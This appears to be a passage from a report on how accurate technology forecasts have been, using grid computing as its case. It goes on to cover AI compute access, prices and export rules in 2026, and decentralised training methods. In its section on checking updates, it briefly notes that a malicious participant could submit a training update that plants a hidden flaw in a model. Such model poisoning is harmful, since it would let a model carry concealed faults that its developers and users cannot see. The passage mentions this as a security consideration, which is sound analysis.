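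*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. A forecast counted as a success if it missed the event's date by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 1998 for 2008 could be off by three years, so it would succeed if the event happened between 2005 and 2011.

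Only the time horizon and the forecasting method made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts based on numerical data were the most accurate. Experts predicted the most events that eventually happened, but were worse at predicting when. A 2012 extension of the project checked 1,055 forecasts and again found that those based on numerical trends and those with short horizons did best.

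Under the same rule, the grid's founders have a mixed record. Foster and Kesselman's ten-year forecast arguably passes, since Amazon opened EC2 within the window, but their five-year forecast fails. In late 2009, Anderson forecast exaFLOPS computing for 2010, which gave him a window of only a few months, and it arrived in 2020. The window is much wider for distant forecasts. Greenberger's 1964 suggestion about the year 2000 gets almost 11 years on either side, from 1989 to 2011. Most American homes were online by the end of that period, so his suggestion may also pass if an internet connection counts as an "information utility".

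Carie Mullins, who had worked on the first study, later applied the rule to longer-range forecasts in a study for Open Philanthropy, which funds research. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, collected 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, all looking at least ten years ahead. Mullins could check 435 of them, and about 35% of those succeeded. Unlike in the first study, the success rate did not fall for more distant forecasts, and was 34% at ten years and 36% beyond twenty. The two studies used different documents, and Open Philanthropy had chosen Mullins's partly for their analytical rigour, which may explain some of the difference in results.

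Kott and Perconti got a much more favorable result. They collected 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from the work of five authors or projects in the 1990s, including a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to score their accuracy. The average score was 76%.

| Study | Forecasts scored | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | 310 | Event happened within 30% of the time span | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
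| Mullins | 435, at least 10 years ahead | The same | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, about 20–30 years ahead | Technology demonstrated, on sale or in trial use by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Much of the difference comes from how the forecasts were scored. Kott and Perconti gave full credit if any technologically developed country had built and demonstrated a working system, even if it arrived earlier than predicted. They ignored how widely anyone used it, because that depends on markets and politics as well as technology. Grid computing would have passed this test easily, because by the end of 2003 CERN had a grid running and several companies sold the software. The grid's promoters were wrong about things the test leaves out, such as how many people would use it and who would supply it.

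Computing is generally one of the easier subjects for forecasters. In Kott and Perconti's study, forecasts about information technologies averaged 87% accuracy, against 65% for weapons, vehicles and other physical technologies. In Albright (2002), *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, a panel judged 100 forecasts made in 1967 for the rest of the century. Fewer than half were good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct. Albright suggested that steady gains in capability and falling costs were already visible in 1967. Those trends were more useful for predicting what computers would be able to do than who would own them, since cheaper chips made both the home PC and the giant data centre possible.

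These scores also leave out whatever nobody predicted, which Kott and Perconti call perhaps the most profound limitation of their study. Scoring grid forecasts from 2002 one by one would miss a large error, their failure to mention that an online bookseller would become the largest supplier of rented computing.

### Why the records are hard to score

Open Philanthropy commissioned Mullins's study to learn how far it could trust long-range forecasts. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked there, concluded that the organization could learn little from the historical record. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) lists seven reasons, most of which apply to grid computing.

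Vague wording is the most obvious of these errors. A 1964 forecast gave 1971 to 1991 as the period when a central data storage facility "with wide access" would come into use. The decade in which this came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or millions or billions. Foster and Kesselman's "computing power available to users" is also vague, because it doesn't specify whether to count the thousands of machines that people could rent with a credit card but mostly never did.

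Even a precise forecast can't be scored if nobody measures the outcome. Mullins could not settle 43% of the usable forecasts, for lack of time or reliable data. Insight's $19.2 billion forecast would probably have been among them. These gaps may make forecasters as a group look more accurate than they are, because people stop counting the sales of a product that disappoints.

Muehlhauser also found that forecasters rarely said how confident they were. The grid market forecasts gave a single figure for a single year, so we can't tell whether the forecasters thought it nearly certain or only the most likely of many outcomes. It is also hard to tell whether a forecast was impressive or easy without comparing it with a simple method, such as extending last year's growth. Fye and colleagues and Mullins compared the forecasts they studied with random guesses, but Muehlhauser didn't find those comparisons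 convincing.

### The hype cycle

Grid computing seems to fit the hype cycle well, a general pattern that the research firm Gartner introduced in 1995. In this pattern, a new technology attracts publicity and rises to a "peak of inflated expectations". It then falls into a "trough of disillusionment", climbs a "slope of enlightenment" as people learn what it is good for, and ends on a "plateau of productivity", where more and more organisations adopt it.

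Gartner's 2005 chart covered 44 technologies and trends. *Hyped technologies for 2005* (Out-Law News, 2005) named grid computing among them but did not give its position on the curve. In January 2008, a contributor to the blog Grid Gurus thought grids were at the point of recovery, where people stop expecting too much of a technology and accept it on its own terms. By August, the field's main trade publication had dropped "grid" from its name.

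Gartner did better with the cloud. In August 2008, it expected cloud computing to have a transformational impact in two to five years (Gartner, 2008), which was a fair forecast. Its 2012 chart moved the cloud from the peak towards the trough, according to ITPro's *Cloud computing users may be disillusioned says Gartner*, but IDC found that spending on public cloud services kept growing quickly. Opinion may well have soured, but a company that waited because of the trough would have misread the market.

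Few technologies complete Gartner's hype cycle, going from excitement through despondency to wide adoption. In 2016 Michael Mullany, a technology investor, reviewed two decades of Gartner's charts in an article that Machine Learning Times republished. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* extended his work in 2024, using Gartner's placements and some calculations of its own. It found that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies complete the cycle. Many others spread without going through these stages, and six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover.

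So disappointment in 2008 was no reason to expect a recovery. Such counts also depend heavily on how technologies are named. The grid is one of the six in ten that did not recover if grid and cloud computing are separate technologies, but it is a clear example of recovery if the cloud is a later form of the grid.

### Do forecasts from costs beat forecasts from growth rates?

Gray and Carr reasoned from costs, and their work has held up better than the grid market forecasts of Insight and IDC, which depended on rapid growth. A cost argument has the advantage of explaining why customers would change what they do, using prices that readers can check. Gray even named the price movement that would prove him wrong, whereas a forecast of 93% growth a year gives readers much less to test. These advantages don't necessarily make cost arguments the better method.

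But this result depends heavily on which forecasts we compare. The case for the computer utility also rested on costs, and it failed for decades because those costs changed. The case for the network computer failed for the same reason. Three years before EC2 opened, Gray's cost reasoning led him to doubt that most applications would benefit from very large services. But IDC's cloud forecasts for 2012 and 2016 were growth forecasts, and both were close. They are the only market forecasts in this history whose outcomes can be checked, so the growth forecasters' measurable record is rather good.

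Vagueness also makes the forecasts about cost look more accurate. Carr gave no date, so the move to large suppliers could count in his favour whether it took five years or fifty. The blogger Dan Luu ran into this problem when scoring well-known futurists. Luu gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% for accuracy, but could not give John Naisbitt a percentage because his predictions were too vague. Luu still thought Naisbitt probably did better on the big picture than almost all the others. Naisbitt may deserve that judgement, but we would also expect it if readers interpret vague predictions in light of what later happened.

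Mullins's larger sample points against the tempting lesson:

| Method | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 38 of 80 | 48% |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 61 | 16% |

None of these categories exactly matches Gray's arithmetic, so the table does not test it directly. Forecasts made by different methods also came from different documents about different subjects. Nearly all the trend forecasts came from three reports, whose success rates ranged from 20% for food and agriculture to 68% for NASA's *Outlook for Space*. Almost all the expert opinions came from one 1964 report. The 48% may therefore be due as much to the subjects as to the method.

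Still, the evidence doesn't support dismissing trends. It is more useful to distinguish measured trends from growth rates applied to guesses. IDC's 2008 cloud forecast extrapolated from an established market, while Insight's grid forecasts started from figures that were hard to reconcile. Cost arguments seem better for predicting whether customers will switch and what kind of supplier they will choose, while measured trends help more in predicting when and how much. Fye and colleagues found a similar division between experts and numerical methods, but nobody has tested the one between cost arguments and measured trends on a proper sample.

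### Forecasters with something to gain

IBM, Sun, Avaki and Insight stood to gain if customers believed the grid was coming. A vendor can use a large market forecast to attract buyers and investors years before anyone can check whether it was right, and a research firm can sell vendors the report behind the forecast. As New Space Economy points out, companies often publish market forecasts to help raise money, and consultants do so to influence how clients see demand.

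Public bodies can have similar motives. The US Federal Aviation Administration has a duty to promote commercial space launches as well as regulate them. *FAA's Problem of Overestimated Launch Demand Forecasts* (New Space Economy, 2026) reports that the agency published forecasts of launch demand for more than 20 years before anyone reviewed their accuracy, and that the forecasts were too high. Forecasters' assessments of their own accuracy don't help much either. Nucleus Research's *Tech Predictions Accuracy Challenge* reports that 94.2% of the firm's predictions have come true, a far higher rate than any in the independent studies.

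The direction of the errors in grid forecasts also suggests that promotion played a part. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early, and Mullins found the same for long-range forecasts. If the difficulty of forecasting were the only cause, some of the grid's promoters should have been too cautious, but their dated forecasts of grids and volunteer computing mostly predicted too much too soon. The sample is small and the forecasters influenced one another, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

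If a forecaster has an incentive to predict a large market, the forecast is worth checking, but the incentive is a poor reason to reject it. IDC had much the same incentive to predict a large market for cloud computing as for grid computing, and its cloud forecast was right.

### Predicting a product instead of an outcome

Many of these forecasts named a type of product, such as "grid" or "network computer", rather than the service that mattered to users. If the product name disappears while demand for the service grows, it is unclear whether the forecast was right. People can also extend the name to whatever succeeds, as when IBM described the cloud as the next phase of the grid.

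Forecasts in other fields have also had problems with their terms. Mullins found several forecasts of gross national product, a measure that later fell out of common use, and several about Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union, which later broke up. The forecasters could hardly have foreseen those changes, but people who forecast the grid market in 2005 were using a word whose meaning the industry already disputed.

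Suppose someone in 1998 had instead predicted that by 2008 anyone could rent a computer over the internet, without a long contract, for 20 cents an hour or less. This forecast doesn't depend on who owns the machines or what the seller calls them. Sun's price of a dollar an hour in March 2006 was above that limit. Amazon's service met the forecast's terms that August at ten cents an hour, but only for customers admitted to the trial.

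## Who can get AI computing power today, and on what terms?

Anyone with a payment card can rent a single AI chip within minutes for a few dollars an hour, much as the promoters of utility computing imagined. The leading AI developers each use hundreds of thousands of chips or more. To get that many, a company has to build its own data centres or sign contracts worth billions of dollars.

Most AI computing power comes from Nvidia GPUs. Quoted prices are usually for its H100, which went on sale in 2022, or the faster B200. Companies own a mixture of chips, so the research group Epoch AI converts them all into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. One of Google's newest TPUs (chips it designs for its own data centres) counts as about 2.3 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. These ratios don't always match the chips' relative speeds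 on real programs.

### Six routes

| Route | Price | Minimum commitment | Wait | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owning data centres | Billions of dollars at large scale | The life of the equipment | Weeks or months to install chips, often years to get power | Companies with large profits or good credit |
| Long reservation with a hyperscaler | Negotiated; perhaps $2 per H100-equivalent hour for OpenAI in 2025 | Usually a year or more | Weeks to years, depending on size | Customers who can guarantee payment |
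| Specialist GPU cloud | About $2.74 per H100-hour in October 2026 | From an hour to several years | Minutes for one chip, longer for a large cluster | Most businesses |
| Hourly rental | About $3.50 per H100-hour advertised | One hour | Minutes, if a chip is free | Anyone with a payment card, within export rules |
| Public programme | Free | A successful application | Days to months | Researchers and some small firms in the country or region |
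| Paying for a model's output | About $20 a month, or a charge for each unit of text | A month or less | Minutes | Anyone in a country the developer serves |

Companies that buy their own chips must spend heavily before they can use any of them. By August 2024 Google had ordered 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200s for about $15 billion, or about $37,500 each, according to Epoch AI. They also need buildings, cooling and a fast network between the chips. Installation has become quicker. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in GPUs, took about three months to put new chips to work in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

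OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave under long contracts whose prices are mostly secret. A rough estimate is possible for OpenAI, which reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from 386,000 H100-equivalents to about 1.74 million during that year. If it grew at a steady percentage rate, the average was about 900,000:

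$16 billion ÷ (900,000 × 8,760 hours) ≈ $2.03 per H100-equivalent hour

The capacity figures could easily be a quarter too high or too low, so the price could be too. The price also differs slightly from that of an hour on an H100, since newer chips usually cost less for the same rated speed.

Anthropic may have paid much more in 2026. It agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of neighbouring Colossus 2. SpaceX, which had bought the AI developer xAI, owns both. If the whole sum were for Colossus 1, the price would be $5.71 an hour per H100-equivalent. The true price is lower because the deal includes part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

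A small customer can rent from a specialist GPU cloud, sometimes called a neocloud. Massed Compute's *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand* advertises GPUs from $0.43 an hour, presumably for its least powerful chips, with a one-hour minimum, no contract and set-up in about 90 seconds. A whole physical server takes one to three days. These are the seller's own claims, and they don't show how often the chip a customer wants is available.

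Hourly GPU rental also lacks some of the elasticity that made Amazon's early service attractive. Peter Harkins could rent 200 ordinary servers for a few hours because his job could be split into separate pages. Training a large model requires GPUs that constantly exchange data over a fast local network. Few sellers keep a thousand connected GPUs idle for short rentals, so customers who need that many usually have to reserve them.

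### Public programmes

Public programmes charge nothing but limit who can apply and how much computing time each applicant can have. The US National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. Researchers and teachers at American institutions submit proposals, and successful applicants get time on government supercomputers or credits that technology companies donate. TeraGrid's users got their processor hours in much the same way.

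By October 2025, the European Union had chosen sites for 19 "AI factories", which combine a public supercomputer with expert help. Start-ups and small companies can apply for free computing time. One of the quicker routes offered up to 50,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 69 GPUs for 30 days, with a decision within days. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, that is worth about $137,000. This amount is useful for adapting an existing model or training a small one.

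The EU also plans much larger centres, called gigafactories. *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (Xinhua, November 2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that month there would be seven, for about €30 billion in total. Amazon plans to spend several times that amount this year.

Britain's AI Research Resource gives computing time to academics and some small firms, mostly on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 H100-generation Nvidia chips. OpenAI was using about 320 times that capacity at the end of 2025. Public programmes have made AI compute affordable for many people who would otherwise have gone without, but nobody could use one to train a model that competes with the leading ones.

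### Prices in 2025 and 2026

GPU prices fell in 2025 and then rose. In June 2025 Amazon cut its on-demand price for H100 machines by 44%, but in January 2026 it raised the price of some GPU reservations by about 15%. By May, GPU-hour prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Epoch AI thought purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause.

The H100's rental price rose when the chip was already four years old, which is unusual because computing normally gets cheaper. A forecast of access to AI compute based on the falling prices of 2025 would have been wrong within months.

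In mid-October 2026, renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in an index of actual neocloud transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price, from 36 listings by 34 providers, was $3.53. Part of the 29% gap may be discounts for customers who negotiate or commit for longer. If so, a newcomer who rents by the hour pays more than the index price.

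Newer chips cost more. In late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave implied prices of $9.52 an hour for the B200 and $10.85 for the still newer B300. These figures can't show how much more a B200 costs than an H100, because implied prices and transaction prices are different measures.

### A futures market in GPU time

Bernardo Huberman's "computon" failed to become a standard unit of computing. An hour on an H100 comes closer, because every seller offers the same chip. In August 2026 the Chicago exchange company CME announced futures contracts on H100 and B200 rental prices, to start on 5 October, as Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*. Each contract covers a month's rental of one GPU, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *两款算力期货，10月5日挂牌* (2026). The contract's value follows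 a daily index from the data company Silicon Data, which collects prices from hyperscalers, other cloud companies and private deals.

Suppose a start-up will need 1,000 H100s for a month of 730 hours and buys 1,000 contracts at $2.74 an hour. If the index rises to $3.50, the contracts pay

1,000 × 730 × ($3.50 − $2.74) ≈ $555,000

which roughly covers the extra rent. The start-up still has to find 1,000 GPUs. A contract that settles against an index protects a customer from a price rise, but does nothing for one who can't get the chips at any price.

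Trading in AI computing power futures hasn't begun. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) first extended its review to 9 November. Companies negotiate many GPU rentals privately, so there is no large public market to set a reference price, according to 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026). In November the CFTC added at least another 60 days, which rules out trading before 2027. It was worried that prices were opaque and that a few large suppliers could manipulate them, according to 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026), which relayed a Financial Times report. Some people in the industry also say that certain indices rely on unverified listings from retail platforms where few people trade, according to 东方财富网's *美AI算力期货市场推出遇阻* (2026).

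Bautzer (2026) reported in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* that CME complained the review was too long when Kalshi, a prediction market, already offered a similar product. The exchanges Nodal and Architect are also seeking approval for compute futures. Srinivasan (2026) reported in *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* that the start-up Compute Desk has raised $45 million, partly to build technology for physical delivery, in which the buyer would receive the computing itself. Physical delivery would be closer to the market that Huberman and Buyya had in mind.

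### Who owns the chips, and who uses them?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, most of it in its own TPUs. By the same estimates, Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American owners.

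Epoch AI estimates the number of chips sold by dividing chip makers' reported revenue by estimated prices, then allocates the chips among buyers. Nvidia discloses roughly what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, usually about half, but not each customer's share. For that, Epoch AI relies on analysts' estimates and checks them against what each company spent on equipment. The total for the five companies is therefore more certain than the ranking among those that mainly buy from Nvidia.

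The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smugglers may have shipped more than 100,000 Nvidia chips to China in 2024, but closing the gap with the American companies would take millions of chips. Rented computing is a more serious omission when measuring access, because a company can train a model on chips it doesn't own.

OpenAI is the clearest example of this difference. It owned almost nothing and probably used more AI compute than any other developer.

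| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These median estimates from Epoch AI add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, but perhaps only 12 to 16 million were running, so the five developers used roughly 40 to 50% of the working total. The rest ran other companies' models, open-weight models (whose files anyone can download) and systems that choose what people see on social media. Roughly half or more of working AI compute is therefore outside the leading laboratories, but its owners use much of it themselves.

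### Which countries have it?

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) recorded which AI chips nine cloud companies from the United States, China and Europe offered in each of their cloud regions (clusters of connected data centres). They counted the regions that had chips, not the chips themselves. Of 225 regions, 132 had AI chips, in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Of those countries, 24 had chips suitable for training models, and the other nine had only chips for running them. Brazil was the only South American country on the list, and South Africa the only African one.

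The method uses public information that anyone can check, but OECD's *The geography of AI compute* points out that it shows only whether a type of chip is present, not how many there are. The United States and China are nearly equal in this count, with 26 and 22 AI regions, but not in Epoch AI's figures, which measure chips by their owners' nationality. The count also leaves out smaller local clouds, private clusters and public supercomputers, so a country missing from the list may still have some AI compute.

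A customer in Kenya can rent a GPU in South Africa or Ireland, and the extra distance hardly matters for training a model. A government that wants to be sure of access in a crisis has more reason to care where the machines are and who runs them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 48% of them, weighted by investment. Even a data centre inside a country's borders can have an operator that must obey another country's laws.

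### Limits other than price

Money doesn't guarantee access, partly because the chip supply is limited. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, but OpenAI's quadrupled, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's probably grew even faster. When the largest customers reserve capacity years ahead, others must choose from what is left. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and factories in Taiwan make the vast majority of them, so cloud companies can't quickly find another source.

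Electricity takes longer to arrange than chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre needs roughly twice as much power as its chips alone. A cluster of 10,000 therefore needs

10,000 × 700 watts × 2 = 14 megawatts

which is a lot for a university but ordinary for a commercial data centre. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million average American homes. New power stations and grid connections on that scale often take years. This gives an advantage to companies that already have sites with power, and explains why Anthropic might pay a premium for one that was running.

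The need for financing further limits who can build. Hyperscalers now spend most of their operating profits on AI equipment and buildings, and companies without such profits have to borrow. Some use their GPUs as security for loans. Their lenders lose protection if the chips fall in value, which is one reason lenders are interested in GPU futures. A new cloud company can borrow much more easily if a large customer has already signed a long contract, so the choices of a few large customers influence who else can build.

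The law can exclude a customer who can pay and has a willing seller. The United States already restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres in other countries. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department blocked much of this renting with a new rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres abroad to get around the export restrictions.

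The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also applies to customers whose parent company is headquartered in one of these countries, and to a Chinese company's offices abroad, such as in Singapore. Small rentals may not need a licence, depending on how officials interpret "significant". Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported that the rule would take effect after 90 days, but Morrison Foerster, writing on 19 November, said it had taken effect that day.

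The same rule requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the US government fears that some would end up in China. It exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters, provided the exporter reports the transaction. Amazon can therefore expand in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian cloud company. The rule may leave Brazilian customers with plenty of GPUs to rent, but make it harder for them to rent from a local owner.

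### Getting the capability without the chips

Most people who use AI pay a developer for a model's output rather than renting chips. They pay through a subscription or, if they are programmers, by the token (a word or part of a word). A $20 subscription buys a month's use, within limits, of models that took hundreds of thousands of chips to develop. The same $20 would rent an H100 GPU for about seven hours at $2.74 an hour. For writing software or analysing a document, the subscription is far better than the rented GPU.

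The customer can't inspect the model or change it freely, and the developer can raise the price, withdraw the model or refuse the customer. Since September 2025, for example, Anthropic has barred companies under majority Chinese ownership.

Open-weight models offer more independence. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) estimates from benchmark scores that the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale in early December 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was about six months behind. The lag varies by subject. In October, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity. The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they haven't released, so open-weight models are further behind the best model in existence.

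A free download still needs chips to run on. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80, so the model needs at least 13 of them, and in practice two servers of eight. At $2.74 an hour for each chip, keeping them on for 30 days costs

16 × 720 × $2.74 ≈ $31,600

A company with many users can spread that cost across them. A small customer doesn't have to rent the servers, because several clouds sell the output of open-weight models by the token. Thousands of organisations can run a model even though they could never afford to train one.

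But someone still needs chips to train new open-weight models. The November rule could hurt companies such as Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses overseas Nvidia chips entirely. People who rely on its free models, in China and elsewhere, would then wait longer for each improvement.

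## Could AI be trained and run on scattered machines?

A developer that can't get thousands of chips in one building could try to combine chips in many places, much as the grid's founders combined supercomputers. Running a finished model on a distant machine takes very little network traffic. Training one takes far more, but new methods have cut the traffic enough for one group to train a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. That run used roughly a thousandth of the computation used to train a leading model.

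### Gray's test applied to AI

Gray's break-even point in 2003 was 10,000 instructions per byte of traffic. A language model performs about two operations per active parameter for every token it reads or writes. (Active parameters are the ones it uses for a given token, since many large models use only a fraction at a time.) With 100 billion active parameters and four bytes of text per token, that makes

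2 × 100 billion ÷ 4 = 5 × 10^10 operations per byte

This is five million times Gray's threshold, but the threshold has risen because AI chips do far more computing per dollar. An H100 that performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of its peak, and rents for $2.74 an hour does about 5 × 10^17 operations per dollar. The threshold is now about 47 million operations per byte if traffic costs $0.09 a gigabyte, Amazon's standard charge, and about 130,000 at the wholesale price. Running a model takes far more operations per byte than either threshold, so a customer can use a model on another continent at almost no extra cost.

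Training usually involves many copies of the model. Each worker (a GPU, or several GPUs in one place) processes its own share of the text and calculates a gradient, a list of how much each parameter should change. The workers then average their gradients, which keeps the copies identical, and start the next step. Suppose the model has N parameters and a worker processes D tokens per step. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 6ND. The worker sends N values and receives N averaged ones, and at two bytes each that is 4N bytes:

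6ND ÷ 4N = 1.5 × D operations per byte

The size of the model cancels out. If a worker processes 100,000 tokens between exchanges, it performs 150,000 operations per byte.

| Task or threshold | Operations per byte |
|---|---|
| Running a model with 100 billion active parameters | 50 billion |
| Training, with an exchange every 500 steps | 75 million |
| *Break-even at Amazon's charge for traffic* | *47 million* |
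| Training, with an exchange every step | 150,000 |
| *Break-even at the wholesale price of traffic* | *130,000* |

So ordinary training barely breaks even at wholesale prices and fails badly at Amazon's. Speed is a bigger problem than price. To keep an H100 busy, the worker needs a connection of

4 × 10^14 ÷ 150,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10^9 bytes per second ≈ 21 Gbit/s

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts typical home upload speeds at about 60 Mbit/s. It calculates that at that speed, training a 671-billion-parameter model would take about 5,000 years if full gradients were exchanged at every step. Exchanging every 500 steps cuts the required bandwidth, counting both directions, from 21 Gbit/s to about 43 Mbit/s, which many homes have.

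These figures assume that the worker spreads its traffic evenly and keeps computing while it waits. Above all, they assume that the whole model fits on each worker. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so an 80-gigabyte H100 can hold a model of only about 5 billion parameters. Training a larger model requires either several GPUs with fast connections between them or splitting the model.

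### Training with less traffic

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, which lets workers exchange updates rarely. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describes the procedure:

1. Every worker starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each worker trains its copy on its own data for a set number of steps, without contacting the others.
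3. Each worker subtracts its new parameters from the starting ones.
4. The workers average these differences.
5. An "outer" update applies the average to the starting copy, and all the workers continue from the result.

Averaging the copies also works, but Douillard's group got much better models by giving the outer update momentum, so that it keeps moving partly in the direction of earlier updates. According to Epoch AI, workers could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, though the loss grows with the number of workers. Going from one worker to eight has the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5. Nobody has tested the method with anything close to 10,000 workers, but if the trend continued, a run of that size would need six times the computation of a centralised one.

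Workers can also compress what they send. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, divided most of their model's parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position:

(4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) ≈ 146

A worker therefore sent 146 times less data than it would have with full 32-bit values. It stored most of what it left out and added that to its next update, so small changes that kept going in the same direction were eventually sent. Because workers exchanged updates only every 30 steps, total traffic fell by a factor of more than 4,000.

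If the machines are small, the model itself can be split among them. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which each computer holds only a few of the model's layers. A coordinating program sends a piece of text to a machine with the first layers, then passes the output from machine to machine through the remaining layers in order. The corrections then travel back along the same path. In their 8.6-billion-parameter model, the output at each handover would have been 671 megabits, which takes more than three seconds to send over a 200 Mbit/s connection. They designed the layers so that machines could send about 51 numbers per token instead of 5,120, which cut the traffic a hundredfold. Several machines held copies of the same layers, and every 20 steps they averaged a random 5% of their parameters with one another in the background.

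Larger models are better suited to scattered machines. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the traffic between machines but quadruples the computation in each layer. Experience with the grid might suggest the opposite, because bigger jobs there often meant more data to move.

### Checking the updates

BOINC checked volunteers' work by repeating jobs, but Lidin and colleagues tested whether each update improved the model. In each round, a program called a validator took some participants' updates and measured the model's error on a small sample of text before and after applying each one. It also assigned each participant specific data to train on. An update that helped more on other data than on the assigned data got a negative score, because the participant had probably copied someone else's work. The system also scaled the updates so that one abnormally large update could not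 dominate the average.

On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the validator chose 16.9 of them. That wasted about 30% of the submissions, although not all of the rejected ones were bad, because the organisers kept spare participants and capped each round at 20. Running everything twice would waste more. But the method checks only whether the model improves on average, so a malicious participant might submit an update that helps with most text and plants a hidden flaw.

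Avraham and colleagues relied more on controlling who could join. A central server checked each computer's hardware and connection, and whether its copy of the software was unmodified. Participants also had to log in, so the organisers could ban anyone who misbehaved.

### The main runs

Early attempts were small. In 2021 Diskin and colleagues trained a language model with 40 volunteers. Each volunteer's computer worked at its own pace until the group had processed enough text for one very large training step. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes what appears to be the same run and reports that it took 22 days on consumer hardware, compared with more than three months on a standard server with eight V100 GPUs. The organisers admitted only approved participants and assumed their calculations were correct.

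Later runs were far larger:

| | INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Covenant-72B (2026) | Pluralis-8B (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training text | 1 trillion tokens | 1.1 trillion tokens | 500 billion tokens |
| Operations | 6 × 10^22 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 3.1 × 10^22 |
| Participants | Up to 14 approved sites with 112 H100s | About 17 at a time, at least 70 in all, each with 8 or more B200s | Up to about 60 outside machines at a time, 330 in all, plus the organiser's own |
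| Efficiency | Computing 82% of the time | Computing 94.5% of the time | 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a centralised run |

The efficiency figures measure different things. The figures for INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B show how little time the chips spent waiting for the network, but not how fast the chips ran the rest of the time.

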